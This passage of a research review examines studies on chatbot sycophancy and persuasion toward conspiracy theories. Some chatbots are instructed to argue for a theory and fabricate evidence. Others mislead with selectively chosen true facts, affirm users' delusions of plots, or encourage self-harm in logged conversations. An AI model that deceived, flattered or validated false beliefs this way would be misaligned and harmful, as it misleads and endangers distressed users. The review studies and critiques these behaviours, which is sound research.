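In study 1, average belief started at 55, so a rise of 13.6 points moved the typical participant from undecided to leaning towards the theory. The rise in points is a better guide than the researchers' effect size of 1.19, which is very large partly because excluding everyone who scored below 25 or above 75 left an unusually narrow spread of scores to divide by.

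Few people became convinced. In study 1, 7% of the bunking group moved at least 40 points towards the theory, while 16% of the debunking group moved that far away from it. In study 2, one participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o endorsed the idea and made up evidence for it.

The experiments had no group that skipped the conversation or discussed something unrelated. Random assignment therefore establishes only the 26-point gap between the two groups in study 1. Dividing that gap into a rise in one group and a fall in the other assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same, as it did in earlier experiments with the same method.

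Study 4 found no sign that chatbots are more persuasive when they invent more evidence. Gemini made the largest share of false claims but raised belief the least of the three models that mostly complied, while Claude made the smallest share and raised it the most. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini followed its instructions in 88% of conversations, compared with 97% for Claude.

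GPT-5.2 followed its instructions to argue for the conspiracy theory ("bunking") in only 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, which is why belief fell. So a company can build a capable model that usually won't promote conspiracy theories, even when explicitly instructed to.

### True facts that mislead

The truth constraint cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the chatbot did not argue for the theory in 15% of the bunking conversations. In these conversations, it often began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. The chatbot was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, raising belief only 64% as much as standard GPT-4o did.

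Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the chatbot did not comply, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. The figures imply a rise of about 8 points when the constrained chatbot did argue for the theory, so weaker arguments account for roughly 4 points of the drop and non-compliance for the other 3.

A chatbot whose claims were mostly true still raised belief by 8 points, a considerable amount. Even in the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in study 1, 11.5 in study 2 and 5.1 in study 3. The researchers call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Checking the statements one by one would not expose that impression.

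This agrees with the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot that reported only true facts, but selected them to please the user, still did harm. The comparison with study 2 calls for caution because it was not randomised. The researchers recruited participants for study 3 separately, and their average age was 48, compared with 59 in study 2.

### Correction, trust and sharing

After the final ratings, the researchers tried to reverse the effect by having everyone in the bunking group read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talk to a second chatbot that rebutted each false claim. In study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its original level. In study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%.

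These corrections worked, but under favourable conditions. They came within minutes and began with an admission that the first chatbot might have misled people. In ordinary life the warehouse worker would get no such notice and might hear the counterarguments only weeks later, from someone she distrusts.

In study 1, participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and found the misleading chatbot more informative and collaborative. They considered the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after conversations with either chatbot, but more after those with the misleading one. Study 2 had similar results. However, when the researchers pooled the conversations from all four studies in which the chatbot had complied, ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher for debunking. The researchers do not explain this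 discrepancy.

Bunking had much less effect on what people said they would share. In study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to publish it. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After bunking by Claude, Gemini or Grok, the share willing to post in favour rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

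People may be more careful about claims that could damage their reputation than about what they privately believe. That would limit how far a chatbot's false claims spread, but it could also keep friends from finding out what someone has come to believe and challenging it. Nobody published a post in the study, so the result concerns only intentions.

### Persuasion on instruction and spontaneous agreement

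A bunking chatbot argues for the theory whatever the user says, whereas a sycophantic one follows the user's views. If the warehouse worker suggested that orders might simply have fallen, a bunking chatbot would try to talk her out of the idea, but a sycophantic one would probably agree. A sycophantic chatbot might therefore support both sides in one conversation with an undecided user.

The bunking chatbots were also allowed to lie, and they wrote many times as much as the participants. The 13.6-point rise therefore shows how much a chatbot can change an undecided person's belief in a few minutes when someone has instructed it to persuade them. It is not an estimate of the effect of a chatbot agreeing with a suspicion that a user mentions. One such reply probably has a smaller effect, but chatbots can agree without anyone instructing them to, and a user may receive such replies every day.

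A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories may still be sycophantic. GPT-5.2 mostly refused, but it was one of the two models in Conlon and Schwardmann's study of everyday decisions, where the chatbot slanted its arguments towards whatever the user already favoured.

In most experiments on sycophancy, researchers also instruct the chatbot, but to support the user rather than a particular claim. Only the conditions with an unmodified chatbot test whether it agrees with users without being told to.

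### Agreement in a guessing game

Batista and Griffiths tested their mathematical model on 557 people, who tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". Participants told a chatbot (GPT-5.1) their guess and how sure they were, and it then showed them another sequence. They gave three guesses in all.

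The choice of sequence matters. If someone guesses "up by two" and the chatbot replies with 8, 10, 12, the guess looks right, although the sequence fits the true rule just as well. The sequence 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess is wrong. Five groups talked to chatbots with different instructions:

| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Show random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
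| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| None about choosing sequences (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

People did no better with the ordinary chatbot than with the one instructed to confirm their guesses, and it inflated their confidence about as much. Evidence that depended on their own guess held people back. Flattery does not seem to have been the main problem, because people who received praise did, if anything, slightly better than those who used the ordinary chatbot.

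More people dropped out of the random-sequence group than out of the other groups, which may have inflated its success rate. About 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. But even if all the dropouts had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people did worse with the ordinary chatbot than they would have alone. A number puzzle also has no emotional stakes. Someone who has lost her job may be less willing than these participants to give up a guess, even when the evidence is fair.

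### Political opinions and everyday decisions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, on opinions that people care about more. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, questioned another's, and discussed gun control with a third without special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

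Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.0 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

These effects are much smaller than those of bunking, but the two are hard to compare. Many people have settled views on gun control, whereas Costello and colleagues chose people who were undecided. Opinions on gun control also aren't false beliefs, so although the experiments show that agreement can entrench a view, they don't show that it can entrench a false one.

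The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots used facts to support or challenge participants, and others supported or challenged them without facts. The supportive chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging one only when both used facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the guessing game, where selected evidence did more harm than praise did. If the same pattern holds for conspiracy theories, telling the warehouse worker that she is right to be angry would strengthen her theory less than giving her a list of suspicious facts.

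Participants were poor judges of chatbot bias. Rathje and colleagues found that people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is more reassuring about ordinary chatbots. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

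After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between people who decided alone. If sycophancy entrenches views, they should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% predicted that the gap would widen.

This probably happened because the chatbot favoured the user's side but still gave useful information. People who had talked to it were more accurate on tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot raised fewer opposing arguments, and its users' choices were almost as far apart as with no chatbot.

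An ordinary chatbot might likewise moderate a conspiracy belief if it mentioned the fall in orders as well as the developer's purchase. But Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters tied to a person's identity, and a suspicion about the people who ended your career is more closely tied to identity than a choice between investments is.

### Personal conflicts

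*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on quarrels, with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, participants imagined a dispute in which online readers had judged their side wrong, and read a reply that either defended or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

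After the sycophantic conversations about real conflicts, people rated themselves 1.0 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot had disapproved. They were also 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined disputes, the effect on feeling in the right was larger, at 2.0 and 1.5 points. Telling participants that a person rather than an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to these judgements.

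The "dependence" in the title refers to people's intentions. Participants said they were more likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again (by 13%) and trusted it more (by 6% to 9%), but the experiments did not follow their later use. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and chose it again slightly less often. People may enjoy agreement only up to a point, which could explain the difference, since Cheng's team compared a supportive chatbot with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a very agreeable chatbot with a fairly agreeable one.

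The lack of a neutral chatbot also makes the main result harder to interpret, because agreement may have made people feel more in the right, or disapproval may have made them feel less so. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral comparison in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those in the neutral comparison.

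This suggests that disapproval caused much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although the outcomes were not identical. But their participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, so a comparison with a neutral chatbot may understate the effect of agreement.

In the simulations, warning users about sycophancy prevented most of the harm. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. It did not reliably change how strongly people felt they were in the right or whether they wanted to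 make amends.

The results do not rule out a small benefit, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, but that would be far smaller than the improvement in the simulations. Unlike the simulated user, real people apparently became more suspicious of the chatbot without applying that suspicion to what it had told them about themselves.

### Firm believers, long use and lasting effects

The bunking experiments excluded people who already believed the conspiracy theory, though they may be the people most likely to discuss it with a chatbot. Costello and colleagues excluded believers because they differ from sceptics in many other ways, which would have made bunking and debunking harder to compare. Someone who is already 90% sure of a theory can't become much more sure, but a chatbot's agreement could still, for instance, make her less willing to listen to anyone who disagrees. Researchers have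 tested debunking on people who lean towards belief, as in *Just the Facts* (2026), but an equivalent test of bunking would mean deliberately reinforcing false beliefs that people already hold.

The best experimental evidence on longer use is a three-week trial that Ibrahim and colleagues describe in their article on human relationships. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot talked to it every other day. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people significantly more certain of their views than the neutral one, and certainty did not build up over the three weeks. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

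This is evidence against the idea that certainty grows with every agreeable conversation. But the chatbot kept no memory between sessions, and participants discussed personal topics such as relationships and habits rather than returning to a single suspicion. Evidence on long exchanges about one false idea comes from chat logs such as those Mehta and colleagues analysed, which have no comparison group.

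Researchers also do not know how long the effects of bunking last. Everyone who had talked to a bunking chatbot received the correction before leaving, so nobody could check a month later whether an uncorrected belief had persisted. Studies of political opinions and personal quarrels pose less of an ethical problem, but the ones described here also measured effects immediately after a single conversation.

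## How chatbots respond to distressed users

A chatbot's reply depends partly on what the user writes, and a frightened or sad person writes differently from a calm one. If chatbots agree more readily with people in distress, those people could end up with stronger false beliefs even if they are no more gullible than anyone else.

Distress could strengthen a user's belief in a conspiracy theory by leading the chatbot to endorse the theory more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each endorsement raises belief by two points. If the warehouse worker is distressed and gets six endorsements, while a calm colleague asks the same questions and gets three, her belief rises by 12 points and his by six. Amplification is a different effect, in which the same reply would raise her belief more than his. A difference in the chatbot's replies is easier to test than amplification, because researchers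 can send it the same question with and without signs of distress and need no human participants.

### Training chatbots to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal wording and validating language, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model and a Qwen model.

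The original and warm versions of each model answered 1,625 questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. On the conspiracy questions the difference was 5.4 points, a large relative increase because the original models rarely answered them wrong. The article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above these averages and presumably describes particular models and types of message.

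The researchers varied the user's mood by adding a sentence to an otherwise unchanged question. In one example, the user says they have been feeling down about everything lately, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model responds with sympathy and agrees. In other versions, the user expressed anger, happiness, closeness to the chatbot or deference to it, or said how much depended on the answer.

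| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and high or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and any emotion | 12.1 |

Adding a sentence expressing sadness to the question widened the gap between warm and original models by 60%. The question itself stayed the same, so the added sentence must have caused the change. Sentences expressing anger or happiness made no significant difference, so the result applies to sadness rather than distress in general. The warehouse worker may well be more angry than sad, and none of the added sentences expressed a loss of control.

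Stating a false belief also widened the gap, and expressing an emotion as well widened it only a little more. So a user who tells a warm chatbot what she suspects faces much of the risk regardless of her mood.

All these figures compare models trained for warmth with the original models. They support the conclusion that this training makes a chatbot less reliable, especially for sad users, but they do not measure how much a sad message changes an ordinary chatbot's answers.

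To test other explanations, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so training alone did not explain the warm models' errors. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, and refused harmful requests about as often. They apparently retained the knowledge but were less likely to contradict the user. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

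Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the human habit of softening the truth for someone who is struggling, since warmth and agreement tend to occur together in the text from which models learn. The trade-off may be avoidable, because comfort and endorsement were almost unrelated in the Reddit study by Chi and colleagues. Companies also use more elaborate training than Ibrahim and colleagues did, and messages that combine a sad disclosure with a factual question may be fairly rare.

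### Delusional users in simulated conversations

Ibrahim's team sent only one message in each test. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 longer conversations. It based its 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion. Some users believed the AI was conscious or godlike, some depended on it emotionally, and some believed they had received a spiritual revelation.

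A language model played the user for 16 turns, and one of six chatbots replied. The user started calm, became mildly and then moderately distressed, and finally also had thoughts of harming themselves or others. Each fictional user had two versions, one with the delusion and one with only the distress. Another language model judged the replies, and its safety ratings agreed well with those of human raters.

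| Chatbot | Share of turns in which it confirmed the delusion |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 | Under 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B | 53–61% |

The first two are commercial chatbots, and the other four are open models, which anyone can download and run. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the largest open model confirmed delusions far more often than the commercial ones. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their models on examples that comfort users without endorsing their beliefs, but the companies have not published enough detail to check this.

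In the conversations with only distress, every chatbot stayed below 6%, which suggests that distress by itself does not lead chatbots to make up delusions. But these users voiced no delusions, which gave the chatbots little to confirm, so the result does not show whether distress makes chatbots agree more with an existing delusion. To test that, the researchers would have needed users who were deluded but calm.

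The experiment had no such users. The two versions of each conversation shared the same calm opening, and the instructions then made the delusion more prominent as the distress increased. If a chatbot agreed more towards the end, the reason could be the distress, the prominence of the delusion or the length of the conversation.

The experiment does test the reverse effect, that of a delusion on how a chatbot responds to distress. When the simulated users had thoughts of harm but no delusion, OLMo directed them to professional or other support at least once in 66% of conversations. When they also had a delusion, it did so in 22%. For Qwen the figures were 37% and 11%. The two commercial chatbots and the largest Llama, by contrast, recommended support more often when users also had a delusion.

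The weaker models detected the user's distress but continued to reply within the user's story. When the researchers told them to rate the distress during the final four turns, they rated it as moderate at least 88% of the time, with or without a delusion.

These models also often validated users' beliefs when validating their feelings. In conversations with delusions, 73% to 81% of the open models' replies that validated the user's feelings also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% in the other conversations. Longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer recommendations of support when there was a delusion (r = −0.44), but slightly more when there was only distress (r = 0.26). The researchers hypothesize that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the chatbot to depart from the user's narrative later.

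A chatbot that avoids agreeing with a user's delusion may still respond badly by dismissing the user's emotions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both almost never confirmed a delusion, but Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed users' emotions more, with an average score of 0.71 compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5 on a scale from 0 to 2.

None of the fictional users had a delusion of persecution, the kind closest to a conspiracy theory. Companies may also have trained their chatbots specifically to deny being conscious or divine, and that training would not help a chatbot respond to the theory that a city council planned the closure of a warehouse. The low rates for the commercial models therefore may not apply to the warehouse worker's conversation.

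### Eight ways of prompting a chatbot

Aquilina and colleagues also tested whether different prompts would make the four open models safer. The table compares seven of these prompts with a baseline prompt that asked only for concise, natural replies. The last column covers all conversations, with and without delusions.

| Prompting condition | Step before each reply | Fewer confirmed delusions? | More recommendations of support? |
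| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | None | – | – |
| Assess distress | Rate the user's distress | No | Yes |
| Assess delusion | Judge whether the user holds delusional beliefs | Not clearly | Not clearly |
| Guidance only | Write advice on how to reply | No | No |
| Distress and guidance | Rate distress, then write advice | No | Yes |
| Delusion and guidance | Judge delusion, then write advice | Yes | Yes |
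| Summary | Summarise the conversation | No, slightly more | No, fewer |
| Constant safety prompt | None, but with standing safety instructions | Not clearly | Yes |

Telling the chatbot to check how distressed the user is cut the odds that it would enable harm by about two thirds for users without delusions, but the odds hardly changed for deluded users. Summaries may have made things worse because the chatbot restated the delusion just before replying.

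Only the combination of judging the delusion and writing advice significantly reduced confirmation, and it depends on the model recognising delusions. OLMo missed 80% of the turns that contained one, while Llama-3.1-8B labelled 62% of the merely distressed turns as delusional. A chatbot that makes this second mistake might treat the warehouse worker as ill when she asks a reasonable question about who bought the lot next door.

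The comparison between prompts is also imperfect because the simulated user reacted to each reply, so different prompts led to different conversations. A prompt could look better partly because it led to an easier conversation.

### Vulnerable users in real conversations

Simulations cannot show how often real users receive such replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Automated raters first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged whether the replies in the rest could give users false beliefs, which the researchers call "reality distortion potential". The severe level included confirming a delusion about a government plot and presenting invented information as fact.

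The same model rated how vulnerable each user seemed. Acute distress or a major disruption to someone's life, which would probably include losing a job, counted as moderate vulnerability, and an acute crisis counted as severe.

According to a summary by Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 1 in 245 had moderate potential. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

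Some of the severe cases closely resemble conspiracy theories. In one group of conversations, which ran for 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude repeatedly affirmed users' claims that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were plotting against them. It treated technical glitches and ordinary events at work as proof, using phrases such as "SMOKING GUN". Users often asked for this confirmation and built more elaborate stories on it. Across all the conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential, the most common mechanism was agreement with the user, and Claude rarely invented claims outright.

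Conversations with more vulnerable users had moderate or severe potential for harm more often. This is the closest thing to real-world evidence that chatbots respond worse to people in distress. However, the measure combined false beliefs with two other risks: letting the chatbot make moral judgements, and letting it write personal messages or make personal decisions. The analysis also did not adjust for topic. People in trouble talk more about relationships and health, where 5% to 8% of conversations had this potential for harm, and less about software, where under 1% did.

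The ratings of the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's replies may also overlap, because one model made both from the same transcript. A user who says that intelligence agencies are stalking her will probably seem vulnerable for that reason alone. The correlation also doesn't show whether the vulnerability or the belief came first, since believing in such a plot is frightening. The result on sadness by Ibrahim and colleagues is stronger evidence because an experiment that changes only the user's mood avoids these problems, although it comes from artificial messages.

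Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some cut off relationships or lost money as a result, and most showed no regret. When Anthropic looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, people who appeared to have acted on a false belief still gave favourable ratings, whereas people who regretted sending a message Claude had written gave lower ones. A company that relies on such ratings would therefore get little warning that its chatbot is confirming conspiracy theories.

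### OpenAI's estimates of psychosis and mania

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that this amounts to about 560,000 people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

Any group of that size includes people who are already ill, so the estimate does not show how many users ChatGPT affected. The estimate may also include many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. If the detection system wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05% of users, most of the published figure.

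OpenAI's number is not comparable with Anthropic's either, because OpenAI counted users with signs of illness, however well the chatbot replied, while Anthropic counted conversations with replies that could mislead someone. If the warehouse worker came to believe firmly in the plot but showed no sign of psychosis, OpenAI's figure would not include her.

The same announcement described an update to GPT-5 meant partly to stop it affirming unfounded beliefs that might relate to mental distress. In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the updated model's replies met the company's standards, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so judging a reply is partly a matter of opinion. Still, such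 large improvements suggest that a chatbot's response to distressed users depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

### The chat logs of people who reported harm

The most detailed evidence on real users comes from the 19 people whose messages Mehta and colleagues modelled. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the content of every message. On average across participants, 65% of the chatbots' messages affirmed or encouraged the user, and 29% endorsed a delusion. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

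The logs include 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66% of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. One participant died by suicide. The weaker models in the simulations also recognised distress more reliably than they acted on it. The percentages from the logs come from very few people and may not be typical even of GPT-4o.

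Most of the delusions were about conscious AI or scientific breakthroughs, but a few resembled conspiracy theories. Three participants felt that someone was watching them. Another participant gave the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted their shared belief about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

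### Whether hardship came first

If losing control of their lives makes people vulnerable to a chatbot's agreement, job loss, illness or isolation should come before the spiral. The logs seem at first to support this. Sixteen of the 19 participants wrote at least five messages about feeling alone or disconnected, and 15 wrote at least five that mentioned having, or believing they had, a mental disorder.

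These counts cover each person's whole log, so the messages could come from before, during or after the spiral. Moore and colleagues also checked ten messages that the language model had labelled as mentioning a disorder, and agreed with only six of the labels.

In the researchers' short summaries of the cases, the conversations have no common starting point. One person wanted career advice, another discussed mental health problems, and others were writing a screenplay, brainstorming inventions or talking about physics. The researchers don't mention anyone losing a job, but they could easily have left that out when summarizing thousands of messages in a few sentences.

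Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had experienced a spiral for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Many had begun with practical tasks and only later turned to the chatbot for emotional support. Several described lost sleep, financial losses and strained relationships alongside the spiral. People who spoke to CBS News likewise said they had lost time, money and relationships because of their spirals. So hardship can be a consequence of a spiral, much as conspiracy believers in the Dutch panel were more likely to report later that they had lost their jobs. The interviews add little independent evidence, though, because the interviewees included many of the people who had supplied the chat logs.

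Even perfect records of these people could not show that hardship raises the risk, because all of them had a spiral. If 800 of 1,000 heavy chatbot users feel isolated, and 10% of users have a spiral whether or not they are isolated, then 80 isolated users and 20 others will have one. A researcher who studies only those 100 will find that 80% were isolated, and may conclude that isolation raises the risk. Testing that would require comparing them with similar users who had no spiral.

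Recruitment can bias the results further. The support group that many of the 19 participants came from probably attracts people who have few others to talk to, and people whose families talked them out of a delusion within a week may never think of volunteering. Both tendencies would make isolation look more common among people who spiral than it is. People who still believe that the chatbot is conscious may not volunteer either, because they may not think it harmed them, and their absence could bias the estimate in either direction.

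Moore and colleagues cite a study of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Such records cover only psychiatric patients, so mental illness will appear to be involved in every case. Anthropic's sample did not depend on volunteers, but it consisted of single conversations, which did not show what had happened to the users before.

Researchers could partly check this with the existing logs. Eleven of the 19 have dates, so researchers could see whether each person mentioned losing a job, falling ill or feeling lonely before the first delusional message. This check would miss any hardship that people did not mention to the chatbot, and it would need a comparison with the logs of equally heavy users who had similar troubles but did not spiral into delusion.

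## Whether lost control and chatbot validation amplify each other

Nobody yet knows whether a chatbot's agreement strengthens false beliefs more in people who have lost control of their lives than in others. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have studied lost control and chatbot validation together. Such an experiment would compare people with different levels of perceived control, or people who do and don't face an economic or existential threat, and randomly assign some in each group to a chatbot that validates a false belief.

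The closest experiments each varied only one of the two factors. Batista and Griffiths, Cheng and colleagues, and Conlon and Schwardmann varied how agreeable a chatbot was, while Stojanov and colleagues varied how much control people felt they had, without using a chatbot.

The closest real-world evidence comes from the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, they looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. These signs were more common the more vulnerable the user seemed. Amplification would produce this pattern, but vulnerable users may also have received worse replies within this group of conversations, and people in a crisis may tell a chatbot more about what they have done. "Vulnerable" also covered bereavement and illness, and the researchers did not measure sense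 of control.

### Who changed their minds most

Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments to find which kinds of people chatbots moved most. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many personal characteristics at once, to estimate each person's *swing*. This is the gap between the person's expected change in belief after talking to a bunking chatbot and after talking to a debunking one. The estimated swing averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter.

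Of people's characteristics, their attitudes to AI best predicted the size of the swing. Each additional standard deviation of trust in AI was associated with a swing 5.4 points larger. The swing was smaller among frequent users of AI (−4.2 points) and slightly smaller among more educated people (−1.6). Politics, religiosity, race and age were not reliably linked to it. The swing also differed by theory. It was 38.7 points for the idea that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51.

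The swing adds up movement in both directions, so trust adds less than 5.4 points to bunking alone. *Just the Facts*, the 2026 study of debunking, pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and allows a correction. Debunking lowered belief by 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust, and by 17.4 points among people one standard deviation above. That is about 3.4 points per standard deviation, which would leave about 2 of the 5.4 points for bunking. This estimate is rough because the debunking experiments recruited believers and the bunking experiments recruited undecided people.

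Neither article reports a measure of perceived control, income or threat, although the researchers' earlier article, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), mentions the desire for control as a popular explanation of conspiracy belief. *Just the Facts* tested whether debunking worked less well for people who were more certain of the belief at the start, whose friends shared it, or who had already heard many counterarguments. It found no reliable difference for any of these. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking changed their minds more, by 3.7 points per standard deviation, but they answered the questions about open-minded thinking about 12 days after the conversation.

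In the second study in *Just the Facts*, debunking worked better on women than on men by 8.3 points, a difference that remained after correction for testing many characteristics. It did not appear in the first study or in either of the 2024 experiments. Such comparisons can easily mislead, so if one experiment finds that chatbots move people with low control more, researchers should repeat it before accepting the result.

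An easy first step would be to add the seven questions of the Mastery Scale to the next large debunking study. Judging by the precision of the trust analysis, 2,600 participants would be enough to detect a difference of about 2 points per standard deviation of control. This would show whether people who feel little control over their lives are easier to talk out of a conspiracy theory, but it wouldn't test whether chatbots can more easily persuade them to believe one.

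### Four ways lost control could matter

Suppose the warehouse worker ends up more convinced of the plot than a colleague who still has a job, after both have used the same chatbot. Her loss of control could have contributed in four ways:

1. She was already surer of the theory when she started.
2. She trusted the chatbot more, perhaps because it seemed to bring order to a confusing situation.
3. She used it for longer.
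4. She sounded distressed, and the chatbot agreed with her more often as a result.

Only the second is strictly amplification. The others could do as much harm, and a researcher who compared only the two final beliefs could not tell them apart.

### A higher starting belief

People who feel less in control tend to believe conspiracy theories a little more, but the size of the link varies widely between studies. The correlation was 0.06 in the meta-analysis by Biddlestone and colleagues and 0.33 for weather theories in the tornado study. If belief in a theory has a standard deviation of 25 points, someone whose sense of control is one standard deviation lower would start between 1.5 and 8 points higher, whatever the reason for the link.

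Even a small head start could matter with a sycophantic chatbot. Under the rules of the model by Chandra and colleagues, if the chatbot always agrees, a user's chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood rises steeply with her starting belief:

| Starting belief in the falsehood | Chance of becoming 99% sure |
| --- | --- |
| 31% | 10% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 74% |

A user who starts at 40% instead of 31% is more than twice as likely to spiral, even though she weighs each reply the same way. The gap is probably smaller in real life, but a modest difference in what people believe beforehand is enough to create one, without any special susceptibility.

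### More trust in the chatbot

Compensatory control theory suggests that people who have lost control might trust a chatbot more. If they look for order in God or the government, they might also look for it in a machine that answers almost any question. Nobody seems to have tested this with chatbots and conspiracy theories, but some research on other machines is relevant.

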